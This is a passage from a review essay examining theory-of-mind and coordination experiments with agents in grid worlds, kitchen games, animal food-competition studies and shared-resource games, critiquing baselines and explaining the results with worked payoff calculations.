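The baseline agents can easily plan a route for the swap, but they crash every time because they evaluate only their own moves when planning. Each agent's model does include its partner's movements, but treats them as random. In the model, a partner in a corner is equally likely to stay still, step along one edge, step along the other or enter the centre, so it has a one-in-four chance of entering the centre. Pitliya and colleagues explain that the agent observes its partner's position but isn't equipped to use it in planning.

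Suppose it did use that crude estimate. With the illustrative payoffs from the previous section, going straight is worth 8 points if the centre is free and 0 after a collision, and going round is worth 7. The agent would expect

8 × 3/4 = 6 points from going straight, and 7 from going round

so it would go round. It would need no idea of what its partner wants or believes. If it also counted the risk of running into a randomly moving partner on later steps, the two figures would fall to about 4.8 and 5.1, and going round would still be better.

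With these payoffs, an agent should go round whenever it thinks the chance of meeting its partner in the centre is above one in eight. Under the random model, the estimated chance is already one in four. Theory of mind raises the estimate to nearly one, which is much more accurate but leads to the same decision.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. The formula for expected free energy counts utility at every step of the plan. Over three steps, the direct route would put an agent on its target for two steps and the detour for only one. If each step on the target is worth the same, a one-in-four risk of a crash reduces the value of the direct route from 2 to 1.5, which is still more than the detour's value of 1. An agent that counted the risk would then take the direct route and crash. It would take the detour only if it thought the risk was above one half, so in that version of the task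 it would need a good forecast to avoid the crash.

Without a test of this cautious agent, the experiment cannot show which of two differences between Red and the baseline prevented the crash. Red takes its partner's movements into account when it plans, and it predicts those movements from a model of its partner's goals and beliefs. The baseline does neither. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts theory of mind with simple prediction, which treats the effects of other agents as noise. An agent using simple prediction would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it can still leave room for that noise when it plans.

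### Comparisons that would isolate prediction

Several simple agents could be intermediate between the paper's baseline and red. Using the same illustrative payoffs, the table gives the score each would get in the swap against a partner that heads for the centre and against one that goes round and keeps right.

| Agent | How it deals with its partner | Partner goes straight | Partner goes round |
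|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's baseline | Leaves it out of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Keep-right | Follows a fixed rule | 7 | 7 |
| Cautious | Assumes random moves and counts the risk | 7 | 7 |
| Shortest-route | Assumes the partner takes the quickest way to its target | 7 | 7 |
| Past-moves | Counts what the partner did in earlier episodes | 7 | 8, once it has learned |
| Theory of mind | Has a correct model of the partner's goals and beliefs | 7 | 8 |

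Pitliya and colleagues used only a partner that goes straight, and against it every agent except their baseline scores 7. With the other partner, which leaves the centre free, the scores begin to differ. An agent that can actually predict what its partner will do takes the centre and gains a point, while an agent that always gives way does not.

The keep-right agent ignores its partner, so any advantage red had over it would have to come from paying attention to the partner. The cautious agent pays attention but doesn't know where its partner wants to go, so beating it would show that a specific forecast of the partner's behavior is useful. The shortest-route agent knows its partner's target, as red does, but doesn't model its partner's beliefs. An advantage over this agent would be the first sign that modelling beliefs helps beyond knowing goals.

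Comparing red with the past-moves agent tests whether red's reasoning is better than noticing a pattern. The test would need several episodes with the same partner, because in the swap the past-moves agent has to choose before it has seen any moves. Suppose it starts as though it had seen each of the four possible first moves once. It then estimates a 1/4 chance that its partner will move to the centre, which is above the 1/8 threshold, so it goes round. If its partner keeps avoiding the centre, the estimate falls to 1/9 after five episodes and the agent starts to go straight. Red would have an advantage in those early episodes if its model of the partner was correct, but the past-moves agent would overtake it if the model was wrong and stayed fixed.

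A further comparison would keep red's forecast but replace active inference with an ordinary planner that maximises expected reward. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), whose agents predict their opponents from the history of play and also weigh their welfare, suggests that any Bayesian agent with a model of itself and others might do as well as one that uses active inference. There is little reason to expect a difference in the swap. The agents see both positions whichever way they go, so no route offers more information than another and they can choose between routes only by utility.

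Even in the apple task, curiosity explains little of the result. In the appendix, the known apple is worth 10 in the baseline agent's plan, while finding out whether one cell holds an apple is worth at most 0.69 if the chances are even. Red looks elsewhere mainly because it expects purple to take the known apple, and an ordinary planner with the same forecast would have the same reason to look elsewhere.

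Pitliya and colleagues describe the 3×3 board as "a clear and interpretable proof of concept", with larger and more complex settings to follow. This fairly answers complaints about the board's size. They are mainly interested in the design of the planner. By their account, earlier active-inference agents could cooperate only if they shared the same goals, exchanged information directly, or used a model made for one task, such as walking past each other. A planner that keeps two sets of beliefs needs none of this. A small board makes it possible to inspect the whole plan and see that it works as intended.

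A proof of concept shows that a method can work, but Pitliya and colleagues also conclude that agents with theory of mind cooperate better than those without. The strength of that conclusion depends on the agents used for comparison. The missing baselines could have run on the same grid with very little extra computation.

### Beliefs or rules about behaviour

Better baselines would show whether forecasting the partner helps, but these two tasks could not show whether red needs to model its partner's beliefs. Both agents see everything that matters in the swap, and they start with the same knowledge in the apple task. In both tasks, red's first move would not change if it assumed that purple shared its beliefs. The separate set of beliefs, which is the most original part of the design, can affect red's choices only once the two agents know different things.

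Researchers who study animals have argued over the same issue for decades, often about experiments in which two animals compete for food. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* describes the first of these experiments. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed over two pieces of food, and the dominant took nearly everything it could see and reach. The subordinate did much better when it alone could see one of the pieces. It may have understood what its rival could see, but in some cases it might just have avoided the food its rival was walking towards.

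In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) changed the design to vary only what the dominant had seen earlier. They placed food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers while the subordinate watched. In one condition, the dominant's door was shut and it saw nothing. In another, it saw the food hidden, but the experimenters then shut its door and moved the food behind the other barrier. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw everything, and the subordinate faced the same scene when choosing as it did in the control. The experimenters kept the dominant behind a closed door until the subordinate had entered the room, so the subordinate could not simply react to its rival's movements.

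Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings, with 16 main trials for each. The subordinates got more of the food when their rival had not seen where it ended up. Their own choices are better evidence than the amount of food they got, because a rival that does not know where the food is will leave more of it behind whatever the subordinate thinks. The subordinates held back more often when the rival had seen the food hidden than when it had seen nothing, but the corresponding difference for food that had been moved was not statistically significant.

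*Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* reports eight later attempts to reproduce the original result with hidden and visible food. The subordinates again obtained more of the hidden food, but they did not choose it first. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found the preference only with some arrangements of the space, and they suggest that the arrangement affects how intense the competition is. Grid experiments have a similar problem when they report only whether both agents succeeded. In the apple task, for example, an agent may eat because its partner went somewhere else for unrelated reasons.

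Even a clear preference could have another explanation, which *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses as smart behaviour reading. A chimpanzee could follow a rule such as "stay away from food if the rival was facing it when it was hidden", which refers only to what the chimpanzee has seen. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with scrub-jays, birds that hide food again if a competitor watched them hide it the first time. A jay only needs to remember which way the other bird's head was turned to do this.

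Simple explanations of this kind apply to people as well. In *Integrating Social Cognition Into Domain General Control*, Ward (2024) simulates human performance on a range of laboratory tasks and argues that many of the social tasks need no control system specific to social thinking.

Michelson and colleagues recount that the psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli define theory of mind as a function that infers another's mental state from what an individual perceives. They say evidence for such a function must show that the individual could not have done as well without it. To test for this, they redesigned the food contest in three stages. The subject first learns to find food alone, then to leave the better food to a dominant rival that has seen everything. Finally, it faces at least eight new situations in which the rival has seen all, some or none of what happened, so that no single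 simple rule gets them all right.

### The food contest on a grid

Michelson and colleagues spent several years turning this contest into a grid world. In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), they reviewed 21 tasks from research on children and animals and worked out the food contest in detail. They cautioned that researchers could not simply conclude from any test that a program "has ToM". The finished environment, Standoff, uses an 8×8 board.

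A learning agent and its opponent face each other across five boxes. Two treats, one more valuable than the other, appear briefly before disappearing into boxes, and may then move to other boxes. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent follows a script and goes to the box where it last saw the best treat it knows of. It starts closer to the boxes, so it wins if both choose the same one. Once the agents set off, curtains hide them from each other, so the learner has to anticipate the opponent's choice rather than watch it.

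Michelson and colleagues calculated that with five boxes, the large treat has to be worth more than five times the small one. Otherwise an agent could do well by always taking the small treat, without considering the opponent.

Three situations from this contest show how it separates a model of beliefs from simpler rules.

| What the opponent saw | Where it goes | Best choice | "It knows what I know" | "Take the large treat if it missed the last move" |
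|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | The large treat | Small | Small: right | Small: right |
| The large treat being hidden, but not its move to an empty box | The large treat's old box | Large | Small: wrong | Large: right |
| Only the small treat being hidden; the large one was then hidden and the two swapped out of its sight | The small treat's old box, which now holds the large one | Small | Small: right | Large: wrong |

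An agent that works out where the opponent believes each treat is gets all three situations right. An agent using the rule in the fourth column assumes that the opponent knows what the agent knows, so it fails in the second situation. An agent using the rule in the last column tracks what the opponent missed but not what the opponent believes as a result, so it fails in the third.

A longer list of rules could still cover all three cases, and a trained program may learn such a list. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Standoff* with a small neural network that had no special parts for representing another agent. The network watched the treats being hidden and then picked a box. The opponent could have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which made nine combinations. The full set contained 47,040 different trials.

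When the network trained on every combination, it chose correctly at least 97% of the time, but that score alone does not show that it understood false beliefs. When Michelson and colleagues trained it only on trials with no opponent and trials with a fully informed one, as in Penn and Povinelli's first two stages, it did not do well against ignorant or mistaken opponents. It generally did well on new combinations if the treat that was usually correct was the same as in training, and badly if not. Michelson and colleagues conclude that it tended to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

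The opposite approach is to build the reasoning into the agent, as Pitliya and colleagues did. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda's *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* describes an agent with separate components for what it sees, believes and chooses, and a matching set for its opponent. When every component used hand-written rules, the agent made no mistakes in any type of trial.

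The researchers then replaced one component at a time with random output. When the component that works out what the opponent can see became random, the agent still made no mistakes when alone, but it did badly when the opponent's beliefs mattered. This is direct evidence that the agent used the component and that the task needed it. The same component was the hardest to learn. When it was replaced by a neural network trained only on simpler trials, the agent chose correctly in 40–52% of the trials with more complex beliefs, compared with 20% for guessing among five boxes. Using the same network for the agent's own view and its opponent's did not reliably help.

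Pitliya and colleagues' planner would suit this kind of test because its beliefs about its partner are already a separate part of the program. A researcher could overwrite them with the planner's own beliefs and run it again. On the 3×3 boards, the first move should stay the same. In the second situation in the table, the altered planner should take the small treat because it expects its opponent to go for the large treat's new box, while the original should take the large treat. Researchers would need to test other situations to rule out simpler explanations for that choice. Tests with several opponents, only some of which had seen the large treat being moved, would show whether the planner keeps track of what each opponent knows.

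## When both agents model each other

In the corner swap, the agent with theory of mind went round because it expected its partner to take the centre. If both agents reason this way, both go round. They then block each other half the time if they pick sides at random and are not allowed to trade places. Pitliya and colleagues never paired two such agents, so their experiment could not reveal this problem.

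Deeper reasoning about the partner does not remove this problem. An agent of order 0 does not model its partner, an agent of order 1 models its partner as order 0, and so on. In the swap, each extra order reverses the agent's decision.

| Order | What the agent expects its partner to do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No forecast | Goes straight |
| 1 | Go straight | Goes round |
| 2 | Go round | Goes straight |
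| 3 | Go straight | Goes round |

An order-2 agent heads for the centre, just like an agent that predicts nothing, so two order-2 agents crash as the two baseline agents did. The best total requires one agent of even order and one of odd order.

### Three depths of reasoning

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested such pairs with agents that run on a language model. Both agents in a pair receive the same reward, so any failure is a failure to coordinate rather than a conflict of interest. The definitions use Q, the expected return from taking certain actions in state s:

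order 0: choose the action a that maximises Q(s, a)

order k: choose the action a that maximises Q(s, â, a), where â is the action that a partner of order k − 1 would choose

The program describes the board in words to LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, which picks each agent's move without calculating Q. For an order-1 agent, the program first has the model predict what an order-0 partner would do and adds that prediction to the description. For an order-2 agent, the model instead predicts what an order-1 partner would do, given that partner's own prediction of an order-0 agent.

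Mu and colleagues call two orders aligned if they differ by one, because one of the agents then has the right model of the other. For example, an order-1 agent correctly treats an order-0 partner as order-0, but when two order-1 agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as order-0.

The program sets each agent's depth of reasoning, so these experiments show how agents with particular depths interact, but not which depth a language model would use on its own. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes language models as players that settle on one depth and keep it throughout a repeated game. If that is right, a badly matched pair would stay badly matched.

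### Two narrow grids and a kitchen

In the two navigation tasks, each agent has its own target cell and moves up, down, left or right. Agents may not share a cell, trade places or enter each other's target, and the episode ends when both reach their targets. In Game 1, the agents have to choose routes that do not block each other. Game 2 is narrower, and one agent has to step away from its own target to let the other through.

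The third task is a version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned it into a simple grid world in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. A cook can step in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving area. Both receive 20 points for each soup. The Cramped Room layout is so small that the cooks easily collide. Mu and colleagues made a symmetrical version of this room, so the cooks can't use the layout to decide who does what.

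Each pairing ran 30 times, with a limit of 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen. The table gives the average number of steps, counting a failed run as the full limit. Where the two agents have different orders, the second figure is for the same pair with their starting positions swapped.

| Orders of the two agents | Game 1 | Game 2 | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
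| 1 and 1 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 28.2, 30.0 | 30.0, 29.9 | 95.0, 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 6.0, 6.0 | 8.1, 7.1 | 44.2, 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 6.1, 5.9 | 7.1, 7.9 | 48.9, 51.0 |

Two of these pairings match conditions that Pitliya and colleagues ran, and they gave the same results. Two order-0 agents never finished, and an order-1 agent with an order-0 partner finished quickly. But when both agents had order 1, most of the advantage disappeared in Game 1 and all of it disappeared in Game 2, where mismatched pairs almost never finished in 150 runs.

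Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate when their orders are aligned, and that a mismatch leads to too little or too much reasoning about the partner. The corner-swap table suggests a simpler explanation. Agents with even orders make one choice and agents with odd orders make the other, and pairs fail when both agents make the same choice. With only orders 0, 1 and 2, the two explanations predict the same results. Pairing an order-3 agent with an order-0 agent would test which is right. Their orders are far from aligned, but in the swap one would go round and the other straight, so they would pass without trouble. Mu and colleagues stopped at order 2 because deeper reasoning is demanding and people rarely seem to use it.

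### Learning how the partner reasons

An agent that isn't given its partner's order can try to infer it. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that keeps three models of its partner, one for each order. At every step, each model predicts the partner's next action. The agent chooses the best reply to one of these predictions, then checks which of the three were right.

The tests used two rules for deciding which prediction to rely on. Follow-the-Leader uses the order that has made the fewest mistakes so far. Hedge gives all three orders a weight of 1 at the start and multiplies an order's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, each time it is wrong. It then picks an order at random, in proportion to the weights. If orders 0 and 2 predict correctly three times while order 1 is wrong each time, order 1 has about a 2% chance of being picked.

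With partners of a fixed order, both rules worked well. The adaptive agent and its partner finished Game 1 in about 6 to 8 steps and Game 2 in about 7 to 10.5. The slowest runs were with order-1 partners, probably because the agent began by assuming order 0 and had to correct that first. It could learn its partner's order only from situations in which the orders led to different actions. In one kitchen run, no such situation arose in the first four steps. At the fifth, both cooks were trying to move into the same cell near the pot, and an order-0 partner went ahead where an order-1 partner would have waited.

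The adaptive agent also did well in the kitchen with two kinds of partner that do not use a language model, a planner and an agent trained with a changing population of others. It usually classified both as order 0. In a wider comparison across partners, it took 48 or 49 steps on average, depending on the learning rule. The agent trained with a population took 49, so adaptation gave no clear advantage over that agent.

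Pairing two adaptive agents is a harder test. Two copies using Follow-the-Leader took an average of 20.9 steps in Game 1 and 27.2 in Game 2, while two copies using Hedge took 7.6 and 8.6.

The reason is easiest to see in a repeated game that Mu and colleagues used alongside the grids. In each of 15 rounds, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each can score at most 75. Each agent sees only what its partner chose in the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A.

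- An order-0 agent takes its partner's A as given and switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

Suppose two Follow-the-Leader copies play each other, and both use the lowest order when there is a tie. In the first round, each treats the other as order 0, expects it to switch and stays with A. Both see that the other stayed, which only order 1 predicted. In the second round, each treats the other as order 1, expects it to stay and switches to B. This time only order 1 was wrong, so all three orders have one mistake each and the cycle repeats. The copies always make the same choice and score 0, the same score that Mu and colleagues measured.

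Every prediction in this cycle is wrong, although an agent that kept to any one of the three orders would have been right about half the time. Follow-the-Leader is mathematically guaranteed to soon do almost as well as the best fixed order, but only in a stable setting. The guarantee doesn't apply here because the partner keeps switching at the same moment and for the same reason.

Hedge escapes because it picks an order at random. In the first round, two of the three orders predict a switch, so each copy stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. The chance that the two copies do different things is

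2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

Once the copies' choices differ, agents of all three orders predict that their partner will repeat its choice, so the copies stay coordinated. They averaged 68.2 points out of 75, which means they lost fewer than one and a half rounds.

The copies succeed because chance makes them different, and they learn little about each other beyond what they could have learned by tossing coins. They can also try again after each failure, which would be impossible on a board where the first collision leaves them stuck.

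### When a mismatch does less harm

Mu and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the orders matter less. They added a third option to the repeated game, so that two of the three choices avoid the partner's. They also raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Mismatched pairs, which had scored 0 in the original game, now averaged between 40.5 and 66 points. Most aligned pairs did worse than before, and one pairing of orders 1 and 2 fell to 46.5, below most of the mismatched pairs. Two agents that choose at random among three options make different choices two-thirds of the time and average 50 points, so many of these pairs did about as well as they would have by guessing.

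The test changed the number of options and the temperature together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But it suggests that the dramatic results on the narrow grids depend on having few good moves and a model that nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation. Larger boards often offer more ways round a partner, so a mismatch there may add a few steps instead of making the whole episode fail.

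### Targets to divide and targets to share

In the tasks so far, agents fail when they act alike. Other tasks require them to act alike, such as lifting something together. Yuan and colleagues, who proved the 1 − 1/K limit on how often identical agents can choose different targets, built a test called DivvyBench that contains both kinds of task.

Two agents face eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and have ten steps to take them all. They choose at the same time and cannot communicate. An agent can collect a light ball only by reaching for it alone, but both agents must lift a heavy ball in the same step. Some episodes contain only light balls, some only heavy ones, and some four of each. An episode counts as a success only if the agents take all eight.

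Both agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, with extended thinking switched off. Yuan and colleagues labelled one agent the leader and the other the follower, and told both that they reasoned the same way and differed only in this label. The researchers also varied how the agents were told to reason. The simplest prompt, ReAct, instructs the model to think about what it sees and act, without predicting its partner. The theory-of-mind prompt instructs it to compare its earlier predictions with what its partner did, predict the partner's next choice and respond to that prediction.

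| Way of reasoning | Light balls | Heavy balls | Four of each | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction (ReAct) | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of mind with the rules for dividing and sharing targets | 91.3% | 68.7% | 82.7% | 80.9% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Prediction helped agents divide the light balls but made them worse at lifting the heavy ones. Two forms of theory of mind that were more elaborate averaged 58.4%, worse than making no prediction.

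The agents' predictions were right about 92% of the time with heavy balls and only about 30% of the time with light ones. When both agents expect the other to reach for red, both reach for red if the balls are heavy, so their predictions tend to come true. If the balls are light, both avoid red, so their predictions tend to be wrong. Watching the partner's earlier moves did not improve the predictions for light balls. Theory of mind was most accurate in the heavy-ball task, where agents that predicted nothing already succeeded 96.7% of the time.

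Even with light balls, where performance improved, two agents with theory of mind failed in more than a quarter of the episodes. A pair in which the follower just waited would succeed every time, because one agent working alone would collect eight light balls in eight steps, well within the limit.

### A label and a rule for using it

Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative, Theory of Scene, that leaves out the prediction. The prompt asks each agent to decide two things from what both can see: whether the agents are working on the same targets or already have separate jobs, and whether each target needs everyone, needs only one agent, or has to wait for an earlier stage. It then gives a rule for each case. The agents put the targets in the same order. If the targets need everyone, all the agents take the first one. If the targets need only one agent each, each agent takes its share according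 to its role.

With eight light balls, for example, both agents might list them in the order shown, with the leader taking the first and the follower the second. If both derive the same list and the same way of dividing it, they do not need to predict each other.

All the methods had the leader and follower labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the difference between 71.1% and 99.6%. But Theory of Scene needs labels when the agents have to divide targets. With the temperature at 0 and identical descriptions for both agents, success with light balls fell to 0.7%. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised it to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. Success with heavy balls was 100% even without labels.

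The rest of the gain comes largely from the rule for using the label. When Yuan and colleagues gave the theory-of-mind agents the same instructions about dividing and sharing targets, success with light balls rose from 72.7% to 91.3%, closing about 70% of the gap with Theory of Scene. But with heavy balls, success fell from 86.7% to 68.7%. These agents still acted on their predictions, which sometimes conflicted with the rule.

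So the researchers supplied both the difference between the agents and the instructions for using it. This resembles the priority law for the corner swap, where a designer decides beforehand that the agent from the top-left goes first. Theory of Scene is more flexible because the model has to work out which case applies. This is not hard on DivvyBench, because the prompt marks each ball as light or heavy and explains what that means.

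Yuan and colleagues could usefully have compared their method with a fixed rule that involves no reasoning. Under this rule, the agents would take heavy balls together from the top of the list, and then the leader would take light balls from the top while the follower took them from the bottom. This would finish every episode in the fewest possible steps. None of the six methods they compared with their own works this way, so DivvyBench does not show how much the reasoning adds to such a rule.

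### A shared stock

Yuan and colleagues also used two existing tests in which the right division is less obvious. The first is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues designed to study how language models manage a common resource (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). It has no grid, but it follows the rules of a harvesting task. Five agents share a stock of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake. Each month, they privately decide how much to take, and what is left doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses for good. The game lasts 12 months. If the stock is full, each agent can take 10 units a month and it will still grow back to 100.

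In the original version, the agents can talk after each harvest. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested, kept the stock alive for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and many of the others destroyed it in the first month. When the agents could not talk, the four most successful models overused the stock by 22% more. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much helped them last four months longer on average.

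Newer models have done better on a related version. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent has to obtain seven units per round or use up its savings. When the agents could talk but not pass binding laws, 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds, and in 52.5% no agent dropped out because of poverty. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2024 results, but the fish stock still often failed when there was more than enough for everyone.

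When Yuan and colleagues removed the conversation and the reminder, the stock survived for an average of 32.2% of the 12 rounds with theory-of-mind agents and 85.2% with Theory of Scene agents. The total harvest was 155 units with agents that made no predictions, 207 with theory-of-mind agents, and 400 with Theory of Scene agents.

Agents without predictions often worked out correctly that half the stock would grow back, but then each took that half without allowing for the others' catch. Agents with theory of mind expected the others to harvest heavily and tried to harvest first. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own harvest, so predicting that the stock would soon be gone gave it a reason to take more.

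The label explains little of the gain here. The stock is safe if each of the five agents takes 10 units, so none of them has to act differently from the others. The gain therefore has to come mainly from the instructions, which tell an agent to take only its share of a resource that others need too. Yuan and colleagues removed the original reminder because it would have given agents the answer from outside, but their own prompt also gives part of that answer in more general terms.

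Agents that reason alike can also make the same mistake together in this game. In longer runs, Theory of Scene agents sometimes divided the whole stock by five instead of only the half that could grow back. They did this in the same round, which destroyed the stock immediately.

Piatti and colleagues found that models that were better at working out a sustainable harvest from their own beliefs about the others kept the stock alive longer. Accuracy on this test accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models, but accuracy at choosing a sustainable amount when alone accounted for 92%. Stronger models are better at both tests, so the first correlation does not show that theory of mind caused the longer survival.

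### A kitchen in which prediction helped

Theory of mind worked better in the last test, an expanded version of Overcooked with 30 recipes at six levels of difficulty. Two cooks had 50 steps to deliver as many dishes as possible, and only one could use a given pot, oven or chopping board at a time. Yuan and colleagues removed the action that lets one cook send a request to the other.

Agents without predictions delivered an average of 2.41 dishes, agents with theory of mind 3.09, and agents with Theory of Scene 3.67. Yuan and colleagues also compared each method with ReAct at each level, to keep the easy recipes from dominating. Theory of mind scored 1.41 on that measure and Theory of Scene 1.67.

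When the theory-of-mind agents received both sets of instructions from Theory of Scene, their score rose to 1.66. Prediction did not visibly hurt performance here, and the whole advantage of Theory of Scene seems to have come from the instructions. The labels were also more informative than on DivvyBench. The cooks were called Chef and Assistant, which suggests that one should cook and the other prepare ingredients. In one run, the model divided the work in exactly that way, although both cooks could reach every station.

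### What prediction adds

The size of these effects depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues repeated DivvyBench with Gemma-4-26B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-9B, and Theory of Scene succeeded in at least 98% of episodes with each. Theory of mind raised average success from 64.7% to 78.0% with Gemma but lowered it from 84.4% to 82.7% with GPT-OSS. Mu and colleagues used only LLaMA-3.3-70B for their agents, and nobody appears to have repeated their grid tests with a stronger model.

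The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, which uses different games. In one, a player can either send a free signal whose meaning the two players have never agreed on, or pay to show its partner the answer. GPT-5.2 chose the safe, paid option about 75% of the time. When the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy, that fell to about 5%, and it relied on the signal instead, even though the copies did not interpret it consistently. In later checks, more reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Greater ability alone does not seem to solve the coordination problem.

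These findings weaken the claim that theory of mind improves cooperation, at least as an explanation of the corner swap. Giving theory of mind to only one agent lets it predict its partner's actions, but it also makes the two agents different. In Mu and colleagues' pairs of order-1 agents, both agents can make these predictions, but the agents are alike, and the pairs mostly fail.

Yuan and colleagues' data also contain the opposite case. When they showed the two agents the same light balls in opposite orders, agents that predicted nothing succeeded 94.7% of the time, up from 40.7%, because each started at its own end of the list. Agents using theory of mind with a shared list had succeeded 72.7% of the time. On the heavy-ball task, the same change cut success to zero without prediction and to 1.3% with theory of mind. Both kinds of agent had been meeting at the same ball largely because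 they read the same list.

A forecast can still help, as the kitchen results suggest, especially when the partner reasons differently or has already started a job that needs finishing. But two agents that forecast each other in the same way also need a way to decide who goes first. In most of these tasks the agents share a single reward, so a better forecast can only help them reach a goal they already have in common. In GovSim, where each agent was rewarded for its own catch, the forecast gave each agent a reason to take more.

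## Shared resources, scarcity and regard for others

Besides prediction, the amount of a shared resource can change how agents treat it, and so can whether an agent's goal includes what the others get. Researchers have varied both in grid worlds, mostly with agents that learn by trial and error.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. An agent starts by acting at random and keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards what it has just experienced:

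Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the agent eats an apple worth 1, and its best estimate for the next state is also 2. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is about 2.1. Over millions of steps, the agent increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates. When there are too many states to list, a neural network computes the estimates.

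### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in a game called Gathering. Two non-social agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits disappears from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself.

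The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often they fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or hit agents stayed out for a long time, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or hit agents returned quickly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

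A rough calculation shows why self-interest is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and the board grows one apple every five steps. Two agents that share equally get 0.1 apples per step each, while an agent alone gets 0.2, so removing the rival for 25 steps gains 2.5 apples. If aiming and firing take five steps, the attacker gives up about 0.5 apples, and it comes out ahead if the removal lasts more than five steps. But if the board grows one apple every step, both agents already pick as fast as they can, and removing the rival gains nothing. A selfish agent's best choice therefore depends on the supply, as in the one-apple task.

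Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents did not learn to fight. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so some agents may have been peaceful only because they had not learned to aim well. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports a related pattern in which more sophisticated agents did worse than simple ones when resources were scarce, but better when they were abundant.

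### A payoff table from trained agents

A policy in Gathering covers too many situations for anyone to work out its payoffs on paper, so Leibo and colleagues measured them.

They called policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals defectors. They then drew pairs from these two groups, had each pair play an episode, and recorded both agents' returns. They repeated this until the averages settled, separately for each combination of apple supply and removal time. The averages fill a table like this one, with the agent's own return first.

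| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Agent defects** | T, S | P, P |

The result is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering had both, which makes them prisoner's dilemmas. Greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive partner never does.

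The table treats a whole policy as one choice made before the game starts, so it leaves out an agent that fires only after its partner fires. The label "cooperator" means only that an agent seldom uses its beam. An agent trained among plentiful apples learned not to shoot because shooting never increased its reward there. If it stays peaceful on a board with fewer apples, it is repeating what it learned, and its behaviour is not evidence that it values its partner's reward.

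The payoff table also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found prisoner's dilemmas in a hunting game called Wolfpack as well, but there larger networks led to more teamwork, because hunting together was the harder skill. Larger networks therefore had opposite effects in two games that can produce the same kind of payoff table.

### When the stock can run out

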